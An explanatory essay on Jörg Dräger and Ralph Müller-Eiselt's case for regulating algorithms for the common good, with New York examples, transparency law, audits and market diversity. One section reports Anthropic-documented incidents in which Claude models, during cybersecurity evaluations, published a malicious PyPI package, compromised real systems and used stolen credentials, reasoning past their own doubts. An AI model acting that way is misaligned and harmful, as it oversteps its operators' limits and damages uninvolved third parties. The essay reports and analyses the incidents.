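# Jörg Dräger on regulating algorithms and AI for the common good

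## Who Jörg Dräger is and why he rejects both hype and fear

Jörg Dräger is a German physicist and former politician who has argued since about 2018 that society as a whole should decide what algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) are for. He judges them by whether they serve the common good (in German, *Gemeinwohl*), meaning the benefit of society as a whole, rather than by technical feasibility or purely economic aims. He made this case most fully in a book he wrote with Ralph Müller-Eiselt, a colleague at the Bertelsmann Stiftung.

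Dräger was born in Darmstadt in 1968. He studied physics in Hamburg and at Cornell University, where he took a doctorate in mathematical crystallography. He worked as a management consultant and ran a small technology institute before becoming Hamburg's senator for science in 2001, though he belonged to no party. He held the post until 2008 and introduced university tuition fees, which student representatives criticised. From 2008 to the end of 2021 he sat on the executive board of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large private foundation with roots in the media group of the same name, and was responsible for education, integration and digitalisation. Since 2022 he has been executive director of the Kühne Foundation's board of trustees.

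The foundation began its Ethics of Algorithms project in 2017 and later continued it under a new name, as announced in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *“Ethics of Algorithms” is now “reframe[Tech]”*. Several people wrote papers for the project, and these are not statements by Dräger. In *Machines in the Service of humankind?* (2018), for instance, Lischka and Krüger argued against a fatalistic "tech-determinism" by collecting ideas for making algorithms support social needs. Dräger expressed a similar view in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Medialer Diskurs ueber Algorithmen mit blinden Flecken beim Gemeinwohl* (2021). Commenting on a study of media coverage, he said that algorithms and AI can improve people's lives, but that this would take more trust in the technology and a better-informed debate.

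Dräger and Müller-Eiselt published their book in German in the spring of 2019. They say they wrote it to get readers involved, and they are more interested in "social models" than in business models. The English edition, *We Humans and the Intelligent Machines*, followed in March 2020; the translation program DeepL produced the text and editors then revised it.

### Algorithms and "intelligent machines"

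In *Wir und die intelligenten Maschinen*, Dräger and Müller-Eiselt (2019) define an algorithm as an unambiguous sequence of steps for reaching a set goal, such as a cake recipe. Their first software example is bubble sort, which puts numbers in order. The computer goes along the row, compares each pair of neighbours, swaps them if the second is smaller, and repeats the pass until every pair is in order. They also describe algorithms that learn, imagining a self-driving car that slows down early when a ball rolls into the road because it has learned that a child may well run after it.

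The authors use "intelligent machine", often preceded by "seemingly", as a looser name for an algorithmic system, meaning software that makes, prepares or shapes decisions, together with its data, its goals and the way people use it. They write that software can imitate human intelligence and in places outperform it, but only within narrowly defined tasks. It lacks the human ability to combine different facts, transfer knowledge and weigh conflicting interests. According to the foundation's reframe[Tech] blog, they prefer the term "augmented intelligence" because "artificial" suggests that a machine could replace a mind the way an artificial hip replaces a natural one.

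### The argument

*We Humans and the Intelligent Machines* (Dräger and Müller-Eiselt, 2020) starts from the claim that algorithms are neither good nor bad in themselves. The goal matters, and people set it, because algorithms "do what humans tell them to do". People can therefore also choose whose interests the software serves. That choice affects basic rights, because software now influences who goes to prison, who gets into a good school and who receives state support. It is therefore a political choice, and Dräger and Müller-Eiselt want the public to debate it.

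A thought experiment about satellite navigation in the German edition illustrates this. Police close a motorway, and traffic will only keep moving if some cars take a short detour and others a long one. An ecologically minded programmer might send the fuel-guzzlers the short way and the economical cars the long way, which saves petrol overall but lets the owners of luxury cars arrive first. A programmer who cared more about fairness might draw lots, which would use more fuel. There is no technically correct answer. A route planner is therefore neutral only as an idea, because any planner in use reflects a choice between these priorities.

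The authors use this to answer people who trust progress to turn out well. They grant that the Industrial Revolution made most people better off in the end, and they doubt that anyone seriously longs for the early 18th century. But they call it naïve to assume the same will happen again, since the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make.

They also reply to people who fear the technology. In a survey they cite, almost three quarters of Germans favoured banning decisions that software takes on its own. Their reply is that drivers already accept such decisions happily. Anti-lock brakes work without the driver's approval, and German insurers say that these and other assistance systems prevent a rear-end collision in about half of the critical situations where one would otherwise be unavoidable. Human judgement also has faults, including inconsistency and unconscious discrimination.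 Progress should therefore serve society, and *We Humans and the Intelligent Machines*, Bertelsmann Stiftung's summary of the book, quotes them as saying that nobody should try to prevent it.

The reply to the second camp proves less than the reply to the first. If society may decide whom algorithms serve, it may also decide to keep them out of courtrooms. The argument therefore works against a total ban on algorithms, but not against a ban in a single field. Arguing against a ban in a single field requires comparing the software with the people who would otherwise do the job, as the book's New York chapter tries to do.

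### Schools, courts and police in New York

Until 2003, staff at New York's education department assigned high-school places by hand. Pupils could list four schools, and 41% got into none of them, while some held several offers. The economist Alvin Roth, a Nobel laureate, designed a replacement based on game theory. In the standard version of the method, each pupil first applies to their favourite school. Every school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to the next school on their lists, which can drop a pupil it was holding to make room for one it ranks higher. The places become final when no pupil has an application left to make.

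Dräger and Müller-Eiselt report that 96% of pupils now get a school they chose, so the share who miss out has fallen from 41% to about 4%. However, the list of choices also grew from four schools to twelve, which makes it easier to get one of them. The authors say this is not the whole explanation, and their other figures support this. Half of the pupils get their first choice and another third get their second, so about 83% get one of their top two and at most 17% can have missed all of their first four. It is fairer to compare 41% with this upper limit of 17%, which is still a big improvement, though families may fill in a list of twelve differently from a list of four.

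The algorithm did well at the goal people gave it, matching pupils to places, but the new system did not add places at popular schools or reduce the gap between rich and poor districts. Affluent families hire consultants to help with their lists, and children from poorer homes still tend to end up in underfunded schools. The authors acknowledge these limits.

Their figures on welfare fraud show a similar pattern. In 2009 the city carried out 48,000 investigations by hand and recovered $29 million. In 2014, with software choosing the cases, it recovered $46.5 million from 30,000 investigations, or roughly $1,550 per investigation, up from about $600. The authors conclude that false accusations also fell, which is plausible, but they infer this from the smaller number of investigations and don't give a count of people wrongly accused.

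The court example concerns predicting whether a defendant will flee before trial and whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. Judges in New York have only a few minutes to decide on bail, and the toughest requires it more than twice as often as the most lenient. Researchers estimated that judges could have cut the number of detainees by 42% without raising the crime rate by releasing people with a low predicted risk. The book's evidence from practice comes from Virginia, where courts that tried risk-prediction software detained people half as often as courts without it and saw no rise in missed trials or new offences.

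The book contrasts these gains with the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison in 2013. A commercial program called COMPAS had rated him a high risk. The program uses the answers to 137 questions, and its maker keeps the formula secret. The book says that his crime usually brings a suspended sentence and that the score contributed to his long prison term.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis* (2016) gives a less clear-cut picture. Prosecutors had charged Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge mentioned the COMPAS score at sentencing, but later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The justices upheld the sentence. They allowed judges to consider such scores,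 but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required written warnings about the scores' limits. The word "contributed" is therefore defensible, but someone who read only the book would probably attribute more of the six-year sentence to the software than the ruling supports. The case is better evidence for the book's criticism of secrecy, since Loomis could not examine how the program had weighed his answers.

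New York's police software compares several years of crime records with the latest reports to predict where the next offences will occur, and officers patrol the squares it marks, each 100 to 200 metres across. Murders in the city fell by 80% over 20 years and thefts and robberies by 85%, but the authors concede that nobody can say how much of this is due to the forecasts. The decline is weak evidence for the software because the city had also introduced tougher penalties under the slogan "zero tolerance".

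Such forecasts can also confirm themselves. Suppose two districts have the same number of drug offences, and the police happen to send 60 patrols to the first and 40 to the second. If every patrol finds equally many offences, the records will show 60% of the crime in the first district. Software that allocates patrols in proportion to recorded crime will send 60 there again, and the records will keep matching the forecast even though the two districts have equal crime. If the software instead favours whichever district looks worse, the gap will grow. I expect the effect to be strongest for offences that police discover only by looking, such as minor drug crimes, the book's example.

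Burglary and car theft mostly come to light because victims report them, so these reports provide an outside check on the forecasts. The authors describe a similar loop in the courts. A longer sentence makes it harder for a prisoner to find work and keep up with family after release, which makes a new offence more likely, and that offence then appears to confirm the prediction.

### The book's premises in 2026

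Two of the book's factual premises are dated. The first is that AI only handles narrowly defined tasks. This describes a school-matching program as well today as it did in 2019, but not general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are built into many companies' products.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from an accident reported by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told that everything was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, found a fictional company's setup guide with an instruction for staff to install a software package that did not exist. The model decided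 to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for software in the programming language Python. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that didn't require one. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

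Nobody had laid out that route in advance. The model combined facts from unrelated areas and applied them to a new problem, which the book's preface treats as something only people can do. It did much worse at weighing conflicting interests. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026.

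The second premise, that algorithms do what people tell them to do, is harder to assess. In July 2026 Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it revised that view in a longer assessment that also covered a fourth incident. It now found that the models had reasoned with bias, reading the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence to show more clearly that the targets were real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that this was part of the exercise. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models did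 so in about 30%.

A defender of the book could say the models did pursue the goal people gave them. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, and the instructions were wrong about the internet and didn't specify which systems were off limits. I think this supports only the weaker version of the premise.

 People supplied the goal, but the book also needs the goal to settle what the machine does, and here it did not. Nobody who asked for a hidden text in a sealed exercise had asked for malware in a public repository. Anthropic also searched its training process for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. With bubble sort, a programmer can point to the instruction behind every swap. (The findings are the company's own; METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has an agreement to investigate the incidents.)

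The authors warn that even well-designed algorithms can discriminate, and one chapter is titled "Well meant is not well done". But in their New York examples, the problem is in the records, the goal or the way officials use the result, and people who notice it can choose differently. When a system finds its own harmful route to an acceptable goal, people also need to keep it reliably within limits, and Anthropic calls how to do that "unsettled science".

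The fact that people build these systems therefore doesn't establish that people can decide whom they serve. Engineers have yet to achieve that ability for the most capable models. The authors' case against holding back progress is also weaker because Anthropic, which earns its money from these models, supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing frontier development. The claim that society ought to decide still holds because it doesn't depend on how the software works. People chose to run these models without the usual safeguards and failed to check the internet connection, and they can be held responsible for both. Most of the original argument still holds for school matching or risk scores, where officials can specify the goal and inspect the results.

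Dräger's 2021 statement and the book's preface and opening chapter do not discuss an AI system that oversteps its operators' limits. The closest passage is on the reframe[Tech] blog, which paraphrases Dräger and Müller-Eiselt's answer to the fear that superior algorithms will displace people. They say that machines work only on behalf of humans and depend on them for goals and error-checking, which takes human control for granted. In the preface, they do ask where people must put an end to the "threatening omnipotence" of algorithms. They end its German version by saying that it is *still* in people's own hands to make AI serve them, but they don't say what might take that control away.

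## Public debate, transparency and independent checks

If people set the goals of algorithms, someone has to organise how they choose those goals. The first of Dräger and Müller-Eiselt's four demands is a public debate about where society uses algorithms, for what purpose and by what rules. The debate should concentrate on systems that shape people's lives, and cover their goals, design and effects. The second demand is effective control, so that people can find out what a system actually does and object to it.

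### What the debate would decide

The authors have in mind questions like the one in the navigation example, whether to send the fuel-hungry cars on the short detour or draw lots. The book gives no figures, but invented ones make the trade-off clearer. Suppose 1,000 cars reach the closed motorway and each detour has room for 500. The short detour is 5 km and the long one is 15 km. Half the cars burn 12 litres per 100 km and the other half burn 6.

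Sending all the high-consumption cars on the short detour uses 750 litres of fuel in total, while drawing lots uses about 900. The ecological rule therefore saves about 150 litres, but every owner of an economical car drives 10 km further than every owner of a high-consumption one. An engineer can calculate both numbers, but not how many litres equal treatment is worth. A debate might also produce a better rule, such as letting high-consumption cars take the short detour for a fee. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt conclude that carmakers and programmers should not decide the matter among themselves.

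Real route planners already cause such disputes. A planner that looks only for the fastest route may send drivers through residential streets and traffic-calmed zones. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt report that residents in some places are campaigning to close streets to through traffic so that the shortcuts disappear from the software. Many of these residents may never use the app, so they can't protest by switching to a competitor. Their situation is a stronger argument for a public decision than the thought experiment, where everyone affected is a customer.

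Beining (2019), in *Wie Algorithmen verständlich werden*, takes a more relaxed view and counts navigation among the uses that need little explanation. Her paper came out of a joint project of the Bertelsmann Stiftung and another think tank, so even people close to the foundation disagreed about which uses need explaining. She is right about drivers who want directions, since the worst likely outcome for them is a delay. But thousands of individually harmless recommendations add up to a busy road for the people who live on the shortcut. The scope of the debate depends on whether one counts only a system's users or everyone it affects.

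The book's summary doesn't say who has to start the debate. In their preface to *Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen* (Krüger and Lischka, 2018), the German original of the foundation's working paper on making machines serve humankind, Müller-Eiselt and Lischka give a duty to organisations that commission, develop or use a system that affects people's chances in life. These organisations must make a suitably broad discussion possible and involve the people whom the system may affect. Müller-Eiselt and Lischka add that the most important choice often comes before anyone writes code. For example, a school authority can ask for software that allocates existing places better, or ask how to improve what the schools offer.

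A case from Boston suggests that consultation is harder than it sounds. The school authority had a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology redesign its bus routes and school hours. The plan was meant to fill buses, shorten journeys, cut emissions, let older pupils start later and spread school times more fairly between rich and poor districts. The city tried throughout to keep the public informed, but Beining recounts that the new timetable took families completely by surprise. They demonstrated and started a petition, and the authority dropped the project.

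Few people would object to shorter journeys or lower emissions in the abstract. But parents needed to discuss their own child's timetable, which existed only once the algorithm had run, so a useful debate would have to include trial results as well as goals. Even then, protest is an imperfect guide to the common good, because a plan that redistributes convenient school hours must take some away from families who have them.

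Dräger was optimistic that discussion was starting to work. The share of Germans who saw neither particular benefits nor particular problems in algorithms fell from 46% in spring 2018 to 36% that autumn. In Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Knowledge of Algorithms Limited among Europeans* (2019), he called developments in Germany "a clear indication" that intensive discussion with people about new technologies was worthwhile. That is a lot to conclude from these figures, because they come from two separate surveys and people can form an opinion without having learned anything.

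Later findings were less encouraging. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2021) found that media coverage focused on economic progress and efficiency, and less often mentioned benefits for the common good and publicly funded fields such as medicine. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Algorithmen und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022) reported that acceptance of automated decisions had grown, even for controversial uses, although much of the population could hardly judge the consequences. In its summary of the book, the foundation had urged society to deal with algorithms "before we get used to them", but the growing acceptance suggests that many Germans got used to them before society had done so.

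### Four requirements for control

The demand for control means that people must be able to recognise when a decision is algorithmic. In case of doubt, they or an independent third party must also be able to verify, understand and contest it.

People first need to recognise that an algorithm is being used, because they can't challenge a decision they don't know about. Beining gives the example of hiring, where German law forbids discrimination but does little to protect applicants who don't know that software analysed their applications, or on what basis. Fewer than half of Europeans know that lenders and personnel departments use algorithms.

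This is also the part on which Dräger has personally been most explicit. In the foundation's February 2019 statement, he backed stricter oversight and called for a "ban on masking algorithms". The phrase probably plays on the German *Vermummungsverbot*, which forbids demonstrators to cover their faces. He was responding to a survey of 10,960 people across the European Union, in which three quarters wanted tighter controls. They wanted decisions that were easier to understand, labels on automated decisions and the right to have a human review them.

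In his individual statements, Dräger says much less about audits, which are independent checks of whether a system pursues acceptable goals without unlawful or unfair effects. In the February statement, he does not say who should carry them out or what they should examine. The joint book is a better source for the institutional detail. In the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that April, he argued that Germany was having the wrong debate about AI by treating humans and machines as enemies. His website also lists a talk called "Educating the Algorithm", about making sure that automated decisions in education match society's values.

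Verification has to cover how a system is used as well as its software. Krüger and Lischka describe a list in Chicago that estimated each person's risk of becoming involved in crime. The city developed it for prevention, but it ended up being used in criminal investigations. An auditor who read only the code would have missed this. Krüger and Lischka therefore look at the whole process around a system, including whether there are enough staff and whether they understand the forecasts and feel free to overrule them.

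Beining distinguishes transparency, which means giving affected people information, from comprehensibility, which means presenting it so that they can see how a system may affect their lives. Comprehensibility is a separate requirement because even complete information can be useless. Someone who is refused a loan, for example, needs to know which facts counted against them and what would have changed the result, and they won't learn that from a thousand pages of code.

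Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, depends on the other three. The book gives an example from the 1980s, when James Vacca, who later sat on New York's city council, was a district manager in the Bronx. He thought the local police station had too few officers. The responsible agency told him the district's crime rate was too low for more, but would not give him the formula behind the figure. Vacca knew the decision rested on a calculation but had no way to question it. Eric Loomis had the same problem with his risk score three decades later.

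Openness can also defeat a system's purpose. If a welfare office publishes exactly which patterns trigger a fraud investigation, people who cheat can avoid them. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt nevertheless want the greatest possible transparency in welfare, because people under investigation in New York can see very little of the criteria. The independent third parties they mention offer one solution, since an auditor can examine the full criteria in confidence while the person under investigation learns enough about their own case to answer it.

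To turn such principles into practical instructions, the foundation and the think tank iRights.Lab developed a catalogue of quality criteria and published it in 2019 as the Algo.Rules. Under the nine rules, designers and operators should, among other things, document a system's goals and expected effects, label it, keep it understandable and provide a way to complain. The rules overlap with much of the book's second demand. But they are voluntary, so the people they help most are those whose software comes from a conscientious developer.

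### Who should check, and how closely

Dräger and Müller-Eiselt want scrutiny to depend on what a system does to people. They contrast driver assistance, which worries few people, with software that decides on early release from prison, because society has a different stake in how the state uses force. The closest public attention should go to decisions that affect basic rights.

To make this more exact, Beining cites questions that Kilian Vieth and Ben Wagner devised for the foundation. They ask whether the system assesses people, how much political and economic power its operator has, how heavily the people it assesses depend on the result, and how many of them there are. A spell-checker raises little concern on any of these counts, while New York's school matching raises a good deal because a public authority uses it to place about 80,000 children a year who have few alternatives.

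This explains why the authors reject a standard technical inspection for every algorithm. Inspecting bubble sort, a simple sorting algorithm, would protect nobody. They also see no need for a separate algorithm law. They say lawmakers should "above all" add to existing laws and strengthen established supervisors, such as those for finance and medicines. Under this approach, called sectoral supervision, the authorities already responsible for a field also oversee its algorithms.

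There are good reasons to regulate algorithms through existing laws and regulators. The same ranking software can sort holiday photos or job applicants, so a law aimed at the technique would cover both uses, while discrimination law covers only the one that can do harm. Financial supervisors also already know how to recognise irresponsible lending, which a new algorithm authority would have to learn. This approach isn't necessarily lenient. Medicines regulators require evidence before a product goes on sale, so extending their methods to diagnostic software could mean strict advance approval.

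Systems are harder to oversee when they have no obvious supervisor or have several. For example, a company might sell one personality score to banks, insurers, landlords and employers. The financial supervisor can examine how the banks and insurers use it, but recruitment has no regulator comparable to the one for medicines, and the landlords may fall outside every authority's remit. If the score is biased against some group, each authority sees at most part of the pattern.

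Data protection authorities work across sectors, but their main law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers algorithmic decisions only within narrow limits. Introducing a legal analysis by Wolfgang Schulz and Stephan Dreyer, the Bertelsmann Stiftung pointed out that processing data is often less risky than the decisions that follow from it, which can harm whole groups. A law focused on each individual's data is poorly suited to finding such harm.

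### The case for an agency or a wider control system

*What strategies are needed to ensure machines serve humankind?* (Lischka and Krüger, 2018) surveys other people's proposals that would fill more of this gap, and does not set out a single programme. Lischka and Krüger pick out several ideas, including an agency to oversee algorithms, impact assessments, quality seals for data and the right for federal anti-discrimination agencies to bring class actions.

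The best argument for an agency is that it could follow the personality score across sectors, from the bank to the landlord. It would also need only one team of specialists, whereas sectoral supervision needs one in every authority. An impact assessment requires an organisation to write down the expected consequences before it uses a system, when it is still easy to change plans. Relying on individuals to complain is a weak check because one rejected applicant cannot tell bias from bad luck. Class actions address this weakness, since a body that compares thousands of rejections may be able to tell the difference.

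Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, started from consumers' weak position. An expert report that vzbv (2019) commissioned argues that buyers and sellers still had similar information in the 1990s, whereas companies can now use huge amounts of data to influence what people buy. In *Algorithmenkontrolle* (2019), vzbv proposed a control system backed by state authority.

The procedure begins with a risk test, for which lawmakers would set criteria such as the effect on basic rights, the operator's power, the danger of discrimination and the number of people affected. They would list uses that normally need regulation and uses that normally don't. A harmless system can become risky after an update or in a new setting, so its operator would have to assess the consequences if there was a well-founded suspicion of risk, even if the system was on the harmless list. Duties would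 increase with the risk, and in particularly sensitive fields such as health and automated driving, a system would need approval before it reached the market. In other fields, supervisors could check systems at any time, order changes and, as a last resort, ban them.

This is closer to Dräger and Müller-Eiselt than it looks. The federation doesn't want to inspect everything either, and it explicitly rejects control by a single institution. It would keep the sectoral supervisors and add a unit to help them with technical expertise. (The book proposes a state agency for algorithmic competence, which might do similar work.)

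The two designs differ most over inspectors' powers. The federation wants supervisors to always be able to inspect a system completely, through technical interfaces that operators of relevant systems would have to provide. It answers the usual objection about trade secrets by binding inspectors to confidentiality. It would also make operators strictly liable, without proof of fault, for damage that occurs when consumers use a relevant system as intended. According to the book's summary, third parties should be able to verify decisions, but the summary doesn't cover what happens when a company refuses to let them in.

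The book and the federation also differ over how effective a human decision-maker is as a safeguard. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's summary, the book describes hiring in which software makes a shortlist and human professionals make the final decision. The federation points to credit scoring, where a bank employee often signs off the result as a formality. It wanted to extend the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions to mostly automated ones. The federation's position is more realistic, since a human may never see an applicant whom the software leaves off the shortlist.

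The federation handles systems that cross sectors better than the book does, but less well than the agency model. A common risk test would at least flag the personality score wherever someone used it. But a support unit can only help a supervisor that exists, so lawmakers would still have to make someone responsible for supervising landlords and employers. The EU later chose a horizontal law, which covers the technology across all fields.

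### New York's transparency law

The book opens with a law that it presents as a model. By 2017 Vacca was in his last term on New York's city council and chaired its technology committee. He did not object in principle to the city's algorithms, but neither the public nor the council knew what data went into them or how they weighted it. That August he introduced a bill to make every city agency disclose the source code of its algorithms. The draft would also have let residents enter data and see a system's result.

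Experts at the committee's hearing objected that the field was still too unfamiliar and that so much openness would endanger security, help people abuse the systems and violate the software makers' trade secrets. Vacca compromised, and the law that the council passed on 11 December 2017 set up a commission of academics and experts to propose, by the end of 2019, how the city should inform the public about automated decisions. Vacca said he was satisfied because the commission had a clear mandate. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt called the vote an important victory and wrote that the trend towards openness and regulation "seems unstoppable".

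The text of the law gave less reason for confidence, because it did not oblige the city to follow the commission's recommendations. It also did not require anyone to disclose proprietary information or anything that would interfere with police work, so the objections from the hearing had in effect become exemptions. Police forecasts, one of the book's main examples of secrecy, were among the easiest systems to shield with these exemptions. The police were already refusing to publish details of their software, even though a trial court had ruled against them.

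In its November 2019 report, the commission recommended a central structure within the city government to guide agencies in their use of algorithmic systems, and the mayor created a post for an algorithms officer. But the commission produced no public inventory of the systems in use, and some of its members had complained that the city was not giving them the information they needed. Two years after the vote, New Yorkers still had no general right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them.

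New York City later adopted more specific rules. Local Law 35 of 2022 requires agencies to report each year which algorithmic tools they have used in decisions that materially affect the public, what each tool is for and what kind of data it uses. This makes systems easier to recognise, but it doesn't let an individual check or contest a result. A 2021 law goes further for private employers, who may use certain hiring software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city gave enforcement to its consumer protection department, a practical solution to the lack of a recruitment regulator. But the rules leave out software whose score counts for no more than an employer's other criteria, so employers can avoid the audit by giving human judgement a larger role, at least on paper.

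Vacca's original bill would also have left some problems unsolved. Publishing the school-matching code would have revealed a method that economists already knew well, but not why popular schools had so few places. When software learns from data, it is often hard to tell from the code alone how it will treat a particular person. Source code would have helped most with something like the police staffing formula of the 1980s, where the whole rule might have fitted on a page. Letting residents test a system with their own data was probably the more useful half of the bill.

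New York's experience therefore supports the book's second demand, that independent third parties be able to verify decisions, better than it supports the law the book celebrates. The city appointed independent experts but gave them no right to see the systems. Beining makes the general point that transparency cannot replace checks by experts. The experts in New York also needed transparency, and without the kind of inspection powers that vzbv proposed, they had to rely on the goodwill of the agencies they were studying.

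## Diversity of systems and competence in the state

Independent checks will miss some errors. The third demand in Dräger and Müller-Eiselt's joint book, for diversity and competition, would limit the damage by preventing any single system from deciding people's chances everywhere. Their fourth is for algorithmic competence, the knowledge that citizens, professionals and public bodies need to use, judge and control these systems.

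### Why a monopoly does more harm when software judges people

In most markets, a monopolist can overcharge customers or neglect quality. One whose software judges people can also repeat the same mistake about the same person. If one employer's hiring filter wrongly rejects everyone with a two-year gap in their CV, someone who spent two years caring for a parent misses out on one job. If every employer in the field uses that filter, that person can't get work in the field at all.

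In their foreword to Fischer and Petersen's *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen weiß und denkt* (2018), a survey report for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, Dräger and Müller-Eiselt wrote that software errors usually affect many people at once. One of their examples was software that systematically screened out job applicants because of where they lived or a mental illness.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, whose filters wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. Whether the employers use separate filters or share one, they will wrongly reject about 1,000 of the 10,000 applications. If ten separate filters err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is one in ten billion. If the employers share one filter, it rejects the same 100 people at all ten and accepts the other 900. An auditor who examined one employer at a time would find a 10% error rate in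 both cases, so finding the 100 people requires comparing results across employers.

A market may not need many suppliers to avoid this. If the ten employers used three independent filters between them, only about one of the 1,000 people would fail everywhere. But the filters must be independent. Three vendors that trained their software on similar records may all penalise the same career gap, which would leave the 100 people no better off than under a monopoly. General-purpose AI models add to this risk, because hiring tools sold under different names can all send CVs to the same model.

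Counting vendors is therefore a poor test of diversity. A better test would be to run the same CVs through every major product and count the qualified people all of them reject.

Large employers do share suppliers. ellexx's *Wenn Algorithmen rekrutieren* gives the example of HireVue, whose software analysed applicants' facial expressions, gestures and speech in interviews for companies including Hilton and Unilever. Shared software could reject the same person at several companies, but the example doesn't show that this happened at these two, since customers of one vendor can set different criteria and pass marks.

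### Different goals, different teams

According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's summary, the book calls for a variety of goals as well as systems, to represent a plural society, avoid discrimination and promote innovation. Ten competing hiring filters that all select applicants resembling the current staff would offer little choice.

The book gives an example of algorithms used in hiring with a different goal. When the neuroscientist Vivienne Ming was lead scientist at the recruitment company Gild, she designed algorithms that searched the CVs and digital footprints of 70 million people for unrecognised skills. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt write that her programs found jobs for people whom companies overlooked because they did not meet the usual criteria. They don't say in this passage how many people got jobs this way. A search through digital footprints will also tend to miss people who leave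 few of them. Those people might do better with a conventional filter, which is an argument for having both.

Diversity in the teams that build software is separate from diversity of systems. Nadia Fischer, who has worked for a range of technology companies, told ellexx that her colleagues were mostly white men in their early thirties, and that she found it very problematic for such teams to shape almost everyone's lives. A more varied team may notice that a filter penalises carers before the product goes on sale. But if that product becomes a monopoly, any error the team misses will reach every employer. Ten competing companies with similar staff may also all overlook the same problem.

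### Access to data

The book's main remedy is better access to data. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt argue that only companies with high-quality data can become serious competitors. The hiring software vendor with the most customers sees the most applications and has the most data on how new employees turn out. It can use this data to improve its software and win more customers, while a newcomer with a better idea has little data to train on. Opening up the data would weaken this advantage.

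Data access could also make the competing systems more alike. Hiring records show how well the people hired performed, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. If the dominant filter has always rejected people with career gaps, the records will contain few successful employees with such gaps, and newcomers who train their systems on these records may reproduce the same prejudice. Data access is therefore a good remedy for high prices and slow innovation, but a weaker one for repeated exclusion. To reduce that exclusion, competitors would also need data from elsewhere, or trials in which employers interview some of the people their software would have rejected.

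In *Was zu tun ist, damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen*, Krüger and Lischka, writing from the foundation's side, ask whether there is enough variety among operating models as well as systems. A public body or a charity might choose goals that no company would find profitable. The Bertelsmann Stiftung has since moved further in this direction. Its current project, described in *Digitalization and the Common Good*, aims for AI to be developed as public infrastructure, preferably with open models that suit the needs of government and public-interest organisations. This would give authorities an alternative to the large companies, though if they all adopted the same public model, they would share its errors.

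Competition is also little help where the state has a monopoly. If a welfare office wrongly suspects someone of fraud, that person can't take their claim to a competing office, so their protection has to come from the right to challenge the decision.

### When one system is better

A serious argument against diversity is that one carefully audited system may be fairer than many poor ones. Suppose the shared filter in the earlier example wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants, while ten independent but badly made filters each wrongly reject 20%. The good filter produces 200 wrongful rejections and the bad ones 2,000. A shared filter is also easier to supervise, since there is only one product to inspect and a correction reaches every employer at once.

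But the good filter still shuts 20 people out everywhere, while the bad ones shut out almost nobody that completely. Employers will prefer the good filter because they miss fewer suitable candidates with it. Applicants have reason to hesitate, because losing all ten chances can end a career, which is far worse than the nuisance of losing two. A shared system is defensible only if those 20 people have a way around it, such as a review by someone who doesn't see the software's decision.

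Having every employer use the same approved product also puts a lot of trust in the auditor. Experts at a workshop on hiring software, whose notes the Berlin think tank interface published, considered checks potentially "highly dangerous" if the auditors were not independent. They also wanted separate checks for each sector because no single procedure would suit all of them. If ten employers each use a different filter and an auditor wrongly approves one, applicants can still try the other nine employers, but they can't if all ten use that filter.

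Whether several systems are better than one also depends on the task. New York's school matching works because all the schools take part in one procedure. Splitting it among competing systems would bring back the duplicate offers. Variety can also make decisions arbitrary, as with bail in the city, where a defendant's chances depend on which judge is on duty. A single system suits allocating places under agreed rules and cases where equal treatment matters most. Diversity is more valuable when nobody knows the right criteria, as in predicting who will be good at a job.

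### Competence for citizens, professionals and officials

Dräger and Müller-Eiselt thought Germany was badly prepared to make such distinctions. In the preface to the German edition, they called German politics' handling of digital change negligent. They wrote that the country had spent years complaining about mobile dead zones and slow internet, while President Obama had a high-level commission working on AI by early 2016. They granted that the federal government had begun to catch up in autumn 2018, but said that politicians, and much of science and civil society, still lacked expertise and too often the will to shape events.

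Dräger complains that Germany lacks politicians like James Vacca, who fought for New York's transparency law. Vacca had the will to take on the city's algorithms, but he had no technical expertise, and early in his career he thought replacing typewriters with computers was a waste of money. A council with its own specialists might have been better able to judge which of the experts' objections to his bill were sound.

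Dräger argues that citizens should be able to judge whether and how an algorithm's decisions matter to them. Anyone who commissions, develops or uses software has to consider its social consequences and ethical aspects. He also wants the public sector to regulate intelligently and use algorithms for the common good. A state agency for algorithmic competence would help the whole administration build the necessary skills.

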